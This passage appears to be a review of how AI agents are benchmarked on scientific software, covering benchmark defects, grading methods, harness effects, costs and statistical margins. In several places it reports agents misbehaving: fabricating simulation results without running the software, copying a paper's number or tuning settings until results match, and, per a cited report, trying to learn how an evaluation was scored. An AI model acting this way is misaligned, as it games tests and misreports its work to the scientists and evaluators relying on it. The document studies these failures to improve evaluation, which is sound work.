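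Agents can do better or worse on workflows than their single-task scores predict. In CompMat-Bench, single tasks and guided workflows ranked models similarly, with a correlation of 0.93, but agents completed more workflows than the product of their single-task scores implied. A study of neuroscience software found the opposite.

### The fly pipeline

Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, had agents build software to analyse videos of fruit flies from experiments in which scientists use light to activate chosen neurons and look for changes in how the flies walk. The analysis has seven stages: the software follows each fly's body, puts the tracks on a common scale, locates 21 points on each fly, computes features such as speed, detects when a fly is walking, divides each leg's motion into steps, and tests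 whether activating the neurons had an effect.

The agents attempted each stage separately, with correct inputs, and then the entire analysis. In the version of the full task shown here, they got the same instructions for each stage as in the separate tests. Each score is the average of three runs, and the pass mark is 1.

| Stage | Claude Code alone | Claude Code in the pipeline | Codex alone | Codex in the pipeline |
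|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following bodies | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Locating body points | 1.38 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.25 |
| Detecting walking | 2.28 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Final statistics | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

(Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex used GPT-5.4, both of which newer models have since overtaken.)

No run of the full analysis passed. The stage scores had already made this likely, since neither agent ever passed the body-tracking stage or the stage that divides leg motion into steps, so multiplying the stage pass rates gives zero.

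More surprisingly, agents did worse in the pipeline on stages they could handle alone. Errors from earlier stages can't explain this for locating body points or detecting walking, because Horstmann and colleagues graded both on separate test data that did not depend on those stages. The agents seem to have put less work into each stage of the longer job. Claude Code trained its networks for fewer rounds, and nearly half of the model files submitted for these two stages did not follow the required format, although the instructions had not changed.

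Supplying correct results partway through the pipeline helped to separate the causes of failure. With correct body tracking, the final statistics still failed in every run. With correct results from all the earlier stages, the statistics code that Claude Code had written in the pipeline passed in two of three runs, and Codex's passed in one. Codex scored 0.83 on this test and 0.73 on the statistics stage alone, so the statistics code it wrote in the pipeline was about as good as the separate test had indicated. Its pipeline failed because the earlier stages passed incorrect results to that code.

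The study also suggests that agents notice their mistakes less often when they lack a clear measure of error. When locating body points, they had such a measure and labelled data, and they submitted their best version in nine of the 11 runs with more than one attempt. When following bodies, they had to judge the quality themselves, often by looking at images. In six of the eight runs with more than one attempt, they submitted a version worse than an earlier one, and in four of those it was worse than their first. An agent that recovers well in a test with an error score may therefore recover poorly in research without one.

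The single-stage tests let agents focus on one task, and a scientist who relied on those scores would have expected working code for stages that later failed. However, three runs per agent on one pipeline is a small sample, and agents may do better on pipelines whose programs print clear error messages.

### Ranking, level or neither

Simplified tests rank systems most reliably when the systems differ widely and the test resembles the real task. For example, average energy error predicted the ranking of crystal models whose errors ranged from 0.036 to 0.148, and results on one docking task predicted how design methods ranked on another. Simplified tests are least reliable when systems perform similarly, which is a problem because people usually want help choosing among the top few.

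To predict how well a system will perform in the real software, a test must also use the same kind of input the system will receive there, and errors must matter in the same way. Codex's statistics code met the first condition when the testers supplied correct inputs. An average energy error fails the second, because a small error near the convex hull matters far more than a large one elsewhere. Scores on knowledge questions also fail to predict the level of performance, as the gap of more than 50 points on MDGYM's harder problems showed.

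A score on a simplified test may not predict results in the real software when a system's output becomes its next input and small errors grow, as in the water simulations. It may also fail to predict them when the real task is far outside the test's range, such as simulating combustion with a force field tested on crystals, or when developers have optimised the score until the leading methods tie.

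Testers can measure how well simplified tests predict results in the real software by scoring several systems on both, and they should include close competitors. With seven systems, the rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while with five the two rankings have to match exactly.

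## Does a pass or a fail mean what it seems to mean?

Comparing a simplified test with the real software only makes sense if the score from the real software is right. That score can be wrong even when the program runs and produces a number, because somebody has to write the instructions, supply the reference value and choose the tolerance. A mistake in any of these can cause a false fail, where the grader rejects correct work, or a false pass, where it accepts incorrect work.

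### Correct answers that fail

SciCode is a widely used test of scientific programming. Each problem breaks a piece of research into steps. The model writes a Python function for each step, and the grader runs the function on test inputs and compares its output with stored answers. By mid-2026 the scores had stalled. The strongest models passed at most 60% of steps and scored within four points of one another, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Either scientific programming was still too hard for these models or something was wrong with the test.

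In *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked all 65 test problems, redoing the physics where necessary, and found 263 defects. One made its problem impossible to grade, so they dropped that problem and classified the other 262 defects. Of these, 192 could make the grader reject a correct solution. They affected 155 of the 287 steps and 58 of the 64 remaining problems.

The researchers corrected the defects and tested 12 models on both versions in the same harness. On the corrected version, the models passed 84–98% of steps, up from 45–60%, and solved 69–92% of whole problems, up from 9–27%. Whole-problem scores rose more because a problem counts as solved only if every step passes, so one false fail makes the whole problem count as unsolved.

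These defects explain why the scores had stalled. Only 132 steps (46%) had no defects that could cause correct work to fail. A model that solved all of those steps would score 46%, and could score higher only if its answers on other steps happened to pass faulty checks.

The rankings also changed. Kimi K3 fell from first to tenth on steps, and Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth on whole problems. On both measures, the rank correlation between the old and new scores is only about 0.3. Some of this change is chance, since most scores come from a single run and Seed 2.1 Pro's original lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was two problems. Even so, the original scores were a poor basis for choosing among these models.

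Most of the defects (177) took knowledge of physics or mathematics to recognise. These were the main causes:

| Cause | Defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated convention | 77 | The sign of one column in a QR factorisation |
| Wrong reference answer | 33 | A sign error in a formula for rotations |
| Dependence on particular random numbers | 22 | A helium simulation that had to follow one random sequence |
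| Tolerance too tight | 13 | Agreement to one part in 10¹⁵ |

(These counts include some defects that did not lower scores.)

QR factorisation, a standard operation in numerical work, splits a matrix A into two matrices whose product is A. The columns of Q have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (4, 3). One correct answer is

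Q = (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and R = (5, 3), (0, 1)

and another is

Q = (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and R = (5, 3), (0, −1)

where each bracket is a row. The second answer flips the sign of Q's last column and R's last row, which leaves the product unchanged. SciCode's grader accepted only one of the two sign choices, and the instructions didn't say which.

Hu and colleagues added the missing sign convention to the instructions. A grader could instead accept both answers by checking that QR equals A and that Q's columns are perpendicular. Stating the convention is simpler when later steps depend on the sign, as they can in SciCode.

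The other causes needed different fixes. For the helium simulation, the grader now checks whether the average energy is within 0.05 hartree (about 2%) of helium's ground-state energy, regardless of which random numbers the program used. The tolerance of one part in 10¹⁵ was too strict because computers store ordinary numbers to about 16 digits, so adding many terms in a different order can change the result by more than the tolerance allowed.

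Correct code can also fail because the grader runs it with a different version of a library. Hu and colleagues ran every solution in two environments, with different versions of the numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy, and counted it as a pass if it passed in either. This recovered seven to nine steps per model, nearly the same ones for every model. *Rules to Tools* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later used the same rule in its main SciCode experiments.

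Stating a sign convention makes a problem easier only by giving the model an arbitrary choice that no amount of skill would let it work out. The researchers examined four models step by step and traced all 164 newly passed steps to documented corrections. They also tightened eight tests that had been too lenient. The main weakness is that all the reviewers helped write the paper, so no independent expert has confirmed the corrections.

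Repairing a test also makes real weaknesses easier to find. The scores above come from runs where the model received expert-written background. Without it, GPT-5.5 solved 65.6% of problems, down from 90.6%. One problem specifies an unusual form of an equation, and without the background, GPT-5.5 and two other leading models silently replaced it with the textbook form. This mistake would have been hard to find among the many false fails in the original benchmark.

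### Faults in agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks have more parts that can break. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in its general benchmark, the parent of Terminal-Bench-Science. Nine tasks relied on something outside the container that had since changed. Eight had too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. In others, the instructions and the tests did not match. For example, the instructions for one task specified a PostgreSQL database query, but its tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

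After the repairs, most of the agents shown scored higher, and every task had been solved by at least one agent. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1%. Tasks that no agent can solve, such as the 18 in DeltaScience, are therefore worth checking for faults.

### Wrong answers that pass

False passes get less scrutiny than false failures, because developers have little reason to report a fault that raises their score. Many of the Terminal-Bench repairs began with reports from users, most notably Z.AI, which develops its own models.

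The simplest false pass comes from an agent that never runs the software. In MDGYM, Kumar and colleagues found that some agents recalled a plausible value from memory or estimated one with a short Python script instead of running the simulation. They couldn't detect this from the number alone, so they read the run records and marked such answers as failures. Fabrication appeared in at most 6% of any model's failed attempts.

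The risk of a model passing by guessing is greatest for quantities that the instructions nearly give away, such as the average temperature. Testers can measure this risk by asking a model for the answers without giving it tools and counting how many pass.

Loose tolerances let honest mistakes through. Suppose an agent makes the "com" mistake from the lithium study, which with ten ions makes the diffusion coefficient 10% too low. Suppose also that the agent's run and the expert's each have a random error of about 2%, so that two correct runs typically differ by 2.8%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the outcomes are as follows:

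| Tolerance | Correct runs that pass | Runs with the mistake that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 62% | less than 1% |
| 5% | 92% | 4% |
| 10% | nearly all | 50% |

A tighter tolerance means fewer false passes but more false fails. Longer simulations reduce both. If the agent and the expert both ran their simulations four times as long, the random errors would halve, and a 5% tolerance would pass nearly every correct run and almost no run with the mistake.

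The right tolerance also depends on how much the quantity differs between right and wrong answers. CompMat-Bench accepts calculated values within 10% of the reference by default. For silicon's lattice constant, a reference of 5.47 ångströms would allow values from 4.92 to 6.02. Germanium's lattice constant is about 5.66, so an agent that mistakenly built its crystal from germanium would pass.

An agent can sometimes pass a test because the test materials reveal the answer. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce a paper's results by running its code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 tasks in the hardest version of CORE-Bench had shortcuts, such as supplied files that already contained the result, which an agent could read without running the code.

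Reviewers can look for such openings before release, which is the purpose of the cheating runs in Terminal-Bench-Science's review. For CompMat-Bench, a reviewer with a relevant PhD checked whether any file in a task revealed the answer, the method or a shortcut. The agents also work without internet access, so they can't look up the published paper. Some agents search for such information. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in a live evaluation had tried to learn how it was scored.

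### Fixed rules or a language model as grader

Zhang and colleagues argue that CompMat-Bench can use fixed rules because most programs in computational materials science have standard input and output formats. A rule can read the value of a setting, including a default the agent never wrote down, and compare it with the reference. The rule gives the same result every time, and the scores don't depend on a grading model that might later be replaced.

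Every additional check can also reject correct work. CompMat-Bench requires an agent to pass every check in a task, and tasks have a median of 12 checks and a maximum of 55. If each check wrongly rejected a correct answer 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, a correct submission would fail a 12-check task 6% of the time and the 55-check task 24% of the time. The actual rate seems to be low, at least for the strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It passed 92 of the 94 tasks, so the checks can have wrongly failed it on at most two.

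SciWorkBench uses a language model as its grader instead. Zhang, Han and colleagues argue that research often requires interpretation and justified assumptions, and that several routes may lead to a good answer. A script written around one route would fail good answers reached by another. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, applies the experts' criteria and is not given the name of the model that did the work.

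This argument is strongest for open-ended conclusions, but it doesn't fit much of the one task the researchers published in detail. One criterion is whether the agent found a maximum voltage discrepancy of 0.0144881 volts, to within 0.00001, which a short script could check more reliably. The task also requires a fair comparison of competing explanations and a conclusion that doesn't go beyond the evidence, and these would be hard to reduce to rules.

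Nobody outside the project can tell how accurate the grader is, because the researchers don't report how often it agrees with experts and leave further validation to future work. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, is also the top-scoring agent, which is a possible conflict of interest. It led Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code by only 0.07 points out of 100. Even with the agents' names hidden, the grader could favor work that resembles its own. Adding a second grader from another company would be a fairly simple check.

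Testers can combine the two methods, and the way Collider-Bench does so seems sensible. It uses a formula to check for wrong values, which can occur even when a run finishes without errors, and a language model to look for fabrication, which can't be detected from the numbers alone.

### How CORE-Bench came to be solved

CORE-Bench's history shows how much a score can change while the model stays the same. In the hardest version, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and must install the required software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The original test had 45 such tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences.

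In late November 2025, the researchers who run the benchmark's leaderboard published results for Claude Opus 4.5. Its best score across harnesses that included their own CORE-Agent was 42% (19 tasks). Within days, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that the same model did better in a harness built on Claude Code, where it scored 78% (35 tasks), according to the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*. The team then checked the answers by hand and found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct ones. Counting those raised the score to 95.5% (43 tasks).

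On 3 December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's authors, announced on the leaderboard's *Insights* page that CORE-Bench was solved. Of the 24 additional tasks counted as solved, 16 came from the change of harness and eight from regrading. The leaderboard shows no regraded scores for the earlier runs, so some of their failures may also have been false.

Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score from 44% to 62%, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower in it (42%) than in another harness (51%). These scores come from single runs, and the Opus 4.1 gap is only four tasks.

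Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues examined the benchmark in a follow-up study published in June 2026. Besides the 20 tasks with shortcuts, they found 15 with errors, including wrong reference answers, badly worded questions and tasks that no agent could solve. The faults had been hard to find earlier because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

Version 1.1 of the benchmark also has a revised grading script. For example, the script now accepts an unrounded result where the reference is rounded, and it no longer rejects the logical value true because the reference is the word "True". This version has 39 tasks, ten of them new.

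The declaration that CORE-Bench was solved has held up. The best agent passed all 39 tasks and several others missed only one. Twelve agents also scored between 84% and 100% on a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. But the scores still depended on the combination of model and harness:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code or Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
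| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex) | 84.6% |

(Reasoning settings differed between some of these runs.)

With Opus 4.5, Claude Code now led CORE-Agent by three tasks out of 39. In December, it had led the best earlier harness by 16 out of 45. Faulty tasks and grading may therefore have accounted for part of the apparent effect of the harness. The comparison is loose, though, because the two versions share only some of their tasks.

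GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower in CORE-Agent than in Codex. In CORE-Agent, it took 56% of its answers from images of figures, compared with 1% in Codex. Reading a figure worked well after the paper's code had run cleanly. When an agent abandoned the original code and used an image instead, only about half of its answers were right. Agents in CORE-Agent also tended to rewrite code they could have repaired. Across all harnesses, targeted repairs succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for rewrites.

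In one task, the CORE-Agent harness's links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 met a similar fault in the same harness, repaired the links and got the right answer. GPT-5.4's score in CORE-Agent therefore reflects both the broken links and the model's failure to repair them.

Nadgir and colleagues also argue that harnesses change which tasks a model can solve. Opus 4.5 passed 32 of the 39 tasks in each of two harnesses, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but it failed only one task in both, so the results differed on 12. Chance would produce nearly the same pattern, since two random sets of seven failures would overlap by about one task on average. The kinds of failure also differed, which is better evidence that the harness matters. Fourteen of the 18 wrong calculations happened in CORE-Agent,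 while all six failures to install required software happened in OpenCode.

### Does the score belong to the model?

MDGYM and SciWorkBench seem to reach opposite conclusions. Kumar and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. The choice of model explained 16.4% of the variation in problem scores, the choice of harness 0.14%, and the particular pairing of the two another 0.98%. Most of the rest came from differences between problems and from chance.

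In SciWorkBench, changing the harness moved scores by up to 15 points for the four models tested in both:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

The two results are compatible because the 0.14% measures only whether one harness is better on average. In SciWorkBench, the gains and losses almost cancel, so the four models average 37.1 in Claude Code and 37.2 in Codex. By the same breakdown, the model accounts for 47% of the variation among these eight scores, the pairing of model and harness for 53%, and the harness itself for almost none. Neither benchmark gives much reason to call one harness better in general, but the choice of harness can still make a large difference to a particular model's score.

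The same thing happens on a smaller scale in MDGYM. On the easy problems, GPT 5.5 solved 67% in Claude Code and 45% in OpenHands, while Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better in OpenHands than in Claude Code. Averaging over all the models hides GPT 5.5's 22-point difference.

Pairing still mattered much less in MDGYM than in SciWorkBench. One reason, as in the comparison with DeltaScience, is that MDGYM's models vary widely in ability. The weakest model also solved so few problems that no harness could have made its score much lower. Another possible reason is that MDGYM's two strongest models come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also make two of the harnesses. The four models in the SciWorkBench comparison come from companies that make neither Claude Code nor Codex, and they may fit one harness much better than the other.

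Chance probably explains some of the smaller differences in SciWorkBench, where the researchers repeated few runs. If a model's score on a single task typically varied by 30 points from run to run, the difference between two averages over 98 tasks would have a standard error of about four points. Chance could then easily produce the differences of six points, but not those of 14 and 15.

A high score can also hide the effect of the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 85 of CompMat-Bench's single tasks in one harness and 86 in another, but it failed only eight or nine in each, so a better harness could not have raised the score much.

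The harness is only part of what surrounds the model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four tasks from astronomy and genetics, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. Each task came with a specialist AI model that the agent could find and run. They varied how much they told the agent, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly they asked it to check its work, how long it could run and how large its language model was. They ran each of the 432 combinations five times on every task.

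The agent's instructions had the largest effect, larger than that of the time limit or the size of the model. The models were three sizes of Qwen3.5, so a wider range might give a different result. Even so, two testers could report quite different scores for the same model because one gave fuller instructions. Asking an agent to check its answer barely changed how much checking it did, but giving it a dedicated checking tool changed its behaviour substantially.

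In one task, access to a scientific tool seems to have lowered the system's score. On 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions, the general language model scored 96.7% alone, and the specialist model available as a tool scored 67.1%. The agents averaged 68.5%, presumably because most of them relied on the specialist model. A tester who saw only the agents' score would greatly underestimate the general model's ability to answer these questions.

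Results also varied between runs of the same combination. In 42% of the combinations, some of the five runs finished and others did not. Wiedmann and colleagues estimate that comparing two set-ups reliably takes about five runs of each. An average over many problems can be steadier. Kumar and colleagues repeated two of their combinations on 50 MDGYM problems, and the success rates varied by only one or two percentage points. Such an average can support a comparison between agents even when a single run doesn't reliably show whether an agent can solve a particular problem.

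## What running the software costs, and what the money buys

The third dispute is whether running the real software is worth the cost. A tester has to pay for the model and for the computers that run the scientific tools, and experts have to spend time building tasks and repairing faulty ones. Which cost is largest varies widely between benchmarks, and so does the best way to save money.

### Where the money goes

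AI companies charge for their models by the token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. An agent usually rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so long tasks use many tokens. In the October 2026 snapshot from Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra used 2.3 billion tokens in 210 attempts at Terminal-Bench-Science, or about 11 million tokens and $24 per attempt. In *HPC-Bench* (2026), where a model improves supercomputer code in a single reply, each reply cost less than four cents.

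Model usage can cost far more than computing, but it can also cost less. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can estimate and control how long they take, used about $86,000 of model access and $7,000 of rented hardware. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of how agents plan experiments, the model bill for all ten agents was about $50, while fitting equations to the data took about 350 CPU-hours per agent. At an assumed price of five cents per core-hour, the fitting for ten agents would cost $175, more than three times the model bill.

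| Benchmark | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| MDGYM | One agent, 200 problems | About 82 hours of running time |
| MDGYM | The whole project, including 12 agents | About $4,000 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | One model, 210 attempts | $383 to $14,180 |
| AutoMat | One attempt at one claim | Up to 96 processor cores for 72 hours |
| *AgentTime* | 3,442 attempts by three agents | About $93,000 |
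| *Beyond Accuracy* | Computing for one agent | About 350 CPU-hours |

The dollar figures are approximate, because testers often calculate them from list prices. More than half of the model cost in *AgentTime* was subscription use valued at list prices, so the team may well have paid less. *BixBench3* (2026), a biology benchmark that lets agents work for up to 24 hours, had incomplete records for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it reports the midpoint of an upper and a lower estimate as that model's cost.

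A higher cost doesn't mean a better score. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Fable 5 cost $14,180 and succeeded in 21.4% of attempts, or $315 per success. GPT-6 Astra cost about $35 per success, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which succeeded in only 15.7% of attempts, cost about $12. DeepSeek's low cost per success is worth less to a scientist without an answer key, who would have to find the successes among more than five times as many failures.

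Expert time is harder to price, but it may be the largest cost. Running all 17 models in the snapshot cost about $64,000. Contributors had built 386 tasks to get the 70 in the benchmark. If each task took ten hours and a scientist's time is worth $50 an hour, both rather low guesses, building them cost $193,000, not counting time spent on reviews. Every tester can reuse the tasks, so this cost matters less as more models are tested, provided the tasks stay difficult and don't need many repairs.

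### What a larger computing budget buys

An agent takes about 25 minutes on average to work through an MDGYM problem. AutoMat allows up to three days, and agents are told to run the full simulation even if it takes a long time. Huang, Cao and colleagues built AutoMat to test whether agents can reproduce published claims in materials science, most of them numerical results that support a paper's main conclusion. Experts wrote a procedure for each of the 85 claims, using files and advice from the original researchers. The agent sees the claim, the paper and sometimes code or data, but not the procedure.

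A second agent grades the attempt from 1 to 5 by comparing the files and the record of the run with the hidden procedure. A score of 4 or 5 counts as a success. Experts independently scored 40 of the attempts, and the grader was within one point of them on 80%. That is decent agreement for an average score, but a one-point disagreement between 3 and 4 changes whether the attempt counts as a success.

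Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code did best, succeeding on 53% of the claims, and GPT-5.4 in Codex did worst, at 23%. Success rates were 37% to 71% when the task included the code, data or trained model that the original result depended on. When the agent had to work mainly from the paper, they were close to zero for every agent except the one using Opus 4.6. A harness designed for the benchmark did no better overall than Claude Code with the same model.

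Incomplete procedures were the most common failure, affecting 47% of the attempts by Opus 4.6. Computing faults (crashes, memory problems and timeouts) affected 14%. Huang, Cao and colleagues also tried a system that read the paper and files but ran nothing. It usually interpreted the claim correctly but often missed settings needed for the calculation, so a much cheaper test could have found some of the same weaknesses.

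The full runs exposed other behaviour that a reading test would miss. Kimi K2.5 used circular reasoning in 22% of its attempts, such as copying the paper's number into its code or adjusting settings until the result matched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut training short or simplified the model in 12% of its attempts. These percentages are approximate because the grader and the experts agreed only moderately on the type of failure.

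The 85 claims also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 31 from a single paper, and an agent that can't get that paper's code to work may fail them all. In the worst case, where all claims from the same paper succeed or fail together, the benchmark would be about as informative as six independent claims, assuming the other 54 are spread evenly over nine papers. The effective number is surely higher than six, but a difference of a few points between two agents on AutoMat is still very weak evidence that one is better.

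Even AutoMat's allowance is small by the standards of research. In *El Agente en acción* (2026), agents used DFT to search for molecular qubits, molecules that can store quantum information, with longer lifetimes. The 16 calculations listed used about 500,000 core-hours, and each took between 3,500 and 109,000. Only three would have fit individually within AutoMat's limit of 6,912 core-hours. The computing time was also hard to predict from the chemistry. A compound with chlorine in one position took 100,000 core-hours, while its bromine counterpart took 23,000. Having ten agents each repeat the whole search would take about five million core-hours, or $250,000 at five cents per core-hour.

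Benchmarks that run real scientific software therefore mostly use small calculations. An agent that does well on them may still be poor at judging whether a month-long calculation is worth starting.

### How small a difference can a test detect?

When Terminal-Bench-Science came out, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0%, and the leaderboard gives a margin of 3.2 points. That is what one gets by treating all 210 attempts as independent:

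standard error = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 210) = 0.032

The margin is one standard error, so a 95% interval would extend about six points on either side of the score.

Three attempts at the same task are not really independent, however. If a model always passed or always failed all three, the 210 attempts would contain only 70 separate results, and the standard error would be

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 70) = 0.055

or 5.5 points. In general, for n tasks with m attempts each and a score of p, it is

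√{p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / nm}

where ρ measures how strongly attempts at the same task agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement. With ρ = 0.5, the standard error is 4.5 points. The true value may be closer to 5.5 for strong models. In DeltaScience, GPT-6.2 Astra got the same result in all five runs on 58 of 65 tasks.

The right margin depends on the claim. Most people who quote the score probably mean it to show how Opus 5 would do on similar research tasks. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty to that claim, and the standard error is somewhere between 3.2 and 5.5 points. For a rerun of the same 70 tasks, 3.2 points is, if anything, too large, because a model that always gives the same result on each task would get exactly the same score again.

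When two models both score around 30%, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times that of either score. The gap must reach about 9 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level if the attempts are independent, and about 15 points if attempts at the same task always give the same result. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, that difference must be about 13 points in the first case and 22 in the second. Comparing the models task by task can detect smaller differences when the same tasks are hard for both.

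By these standards, the rise from 30% to 68% between August and October is far too large to be chance. The top two models in October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were 4.8 points apart, so their order is not settled. Even Opus 5's 7.6-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in August falls short of the 9 points needed. Scores for single fields are much less certain. Opus 5 scored 45.8% on the eight Earth science tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, with a published margin of 10.2 points. That margin would be 17.6 points if its attempts at each task always had the same result.

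More attempts at the same tasks help little when ρ is high. With ρ = 1, a tester could run each task a hundred times and still have a standard error of 5.5 points. Kumar and colleagues ran each agent once on MDGYM's 200 problems because of the cost. At a score of 30%, this gives a standard error of 3.2 points whatever the value of ρ, from slightly fewer attempts than Terminal-Bench-Science uses. (Problems adapted from the same example may still be related, which would widen it.)

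Running each task once can't show how reliable an agent is. *MarkovSim* (2026), a harness for engineering simulations, instead ran six problems three times each. Repeated runs can reveal unstable behaviour on those six problems, but six problems are too few to estimate how the harness would do on engineering simulations in general. A tester who wants to measure reliability and get a precise overall score needs many tasks and several attempts at each, and so must pay more for both experts and runs.

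### When extra attempts look free

Many benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (pass@10). For a short piece of code, nine failures may cost a few cents, and an automatic test can identify the success. On AutoMat, ten attempts at one claim could use 69,120 core-hours, and a researcher would still have to work out which attempt was right. Pass@10 is the same whether a run takes a second or three days, so it doesn't reflect the cost of running the software.

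*SimulCost*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, scores models partly on how much computation the simulator uses. In each task, a model chooses one numerical setting, such as how finely to divide space, while the others stay fixed. The result must be accurate enough, and the model should use as little computation as possible to reach it. The main results cover 11 fairly simple simulators of heat, fluids, solids and plasmas. A twelfth, EPOCH, is a production code that physicists use to study plasmas.

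For the 11 simple simulators, the researchers counted the main arithmetic operations instead of seconds, because seconds depend on the machine and can include the model's reasoning time. They could not count operations for EPOCH, so they timed it on one computer and reported the result separately.

A task counts as a success if the simulation's output is close enough to a reference solution. For successful tasks, efficiency is

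E = (reference cost) / (model's cost)

and failed tasks have an efficiency of zero. When the model gets only one guess, the reference is the cheapest sufficiently accurate run that the researchers found. When it can make up to ten attempts, the reference is the total cost of a plain scan, which usually starts with a coarse setting and doubles the resolution until the answer stops changing. An efficiency of 0.5 means that the model spent twice as much as the reference.

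One of the simulators, which models gas in a tube, shows why the choice of setting matters so much. Its cost is

C = (number of cells) × (number of time steps)

To keep the calculation stable, a wave may cross only a fixed fraction of a cell in each time step. Halving the cell width therefore also halves the time step, so a one-dimensional run has twice as many cells and twice as many steps, and needs four times as many operations. In one example, a run with 200 cells took 355 steps and 71,000 operations, but the result was not accurate enough. A run with 4,096 cells passed, taking 7,184 steps and 29,425,664 operations. Its grid was about 20 times finer, and it needed 414 times as many operations. (The runs also differed in a setting that does not directly affect the number of operations.) In three dimensions, by the same reasoning, halving the cell width would multiply the number of operations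 by 16.

The five models succeeded on 45% to 62% of tasks with a single guess and on 66% to 81% when they could learn from earlier attempts. With several attempts, their successful runs used on average 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as the scan. In a fluid simulation, one model found an acceptable resolution on its first try, using 2.7 million operations. It then doubled the resolution five times, seeking a better one, and the last run failed. By then it had used 40.6 billion operations, about 15,000 times as many as the first run. Its success rate would have been the same whether it stopped after the first run or the fourth.

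The comparison favours the scan because the researchers kept only tasks that their own search could solve. The 1.5 to 2.7 range also leaves out failed tasks. Counting all tasks, two of the five models spent slightly less than the scan in total, but that includes tasks they failed, where spending less is not much of a saving. The models were also old, the newest being GPT-5, and none of them could write a script. A current agent could write the loop for a scan in a few lines, which is roughly what *SimulCost* recommends.

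The results on EPOCH suggest that a model's cost efficiency on simple simulators may not carry over to production software. On the 11 simple simulators, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B were almost equally efficient over several attempts, scoring 0.66 and 0.67. On EPOCH, GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.53, spending less than a third as much as the scan, while GPT-5 scored 0.20, spending five times as much as the scan. Anyone who chose between the two models on the simple simulators would not have expected this difference of more than seventeenfold. But EPOCH is only one program with three physical set-ups, so this is weak evidence about production codes in general.

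Other benchmarks have also begun to grade cost. DFTBench, introduced in *TritonDFT* (2026), scores agents on accuracy and computing cost for 68 crystals. Scoring cost this way rewards an agent for using a coarse calculation when the task is only to screen candidates, as a scientist with a limited computing allocation would. The researchers spent over 500 CPU-hours finding good settings to compare the agents against.

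### Who can run the tests

A university group could probably afford MDGYM's $4,000, but far fewer groups could spend $64,000 on a leaderboard. Many teams rely on gifts from the companies whose models they test. Terminal-Bench received credits for its science leaderboard from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai, among others. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate scientific software, acknowledges computing resources from several model developers.

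Such gifts are an obvious conflict of interest, but they don't show that the results are biased. OpenAI's model led in October, although OpenAI is not among the companies that Terminal-Bench thanks for leaderboard credits. A more likely problem is that outsiders without credits can't repeat the evaluation, and that a developer could make its model harder to test by withdrawing its credits.

Even a well-funded tester faces some barriers. *AutoDFT* (2026), which has agents run VASP, provides its task descriptions, crystal structures and prompts, but anyone repeating the calculations needs their own VASP licence. FEABench, an engineering benchmark that supplied two of the problems for *MarkovSim*, centres on COMSOL, which is also commercial software.

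Free DFT codes such as Quantum ESPRESSO, which AutoMat provides, are often a good substitute for VASP. But each program has its own input files and error messages, so testing an agent on a free code would not show a laboratory that uses VASP whether the agent can operate VASP.

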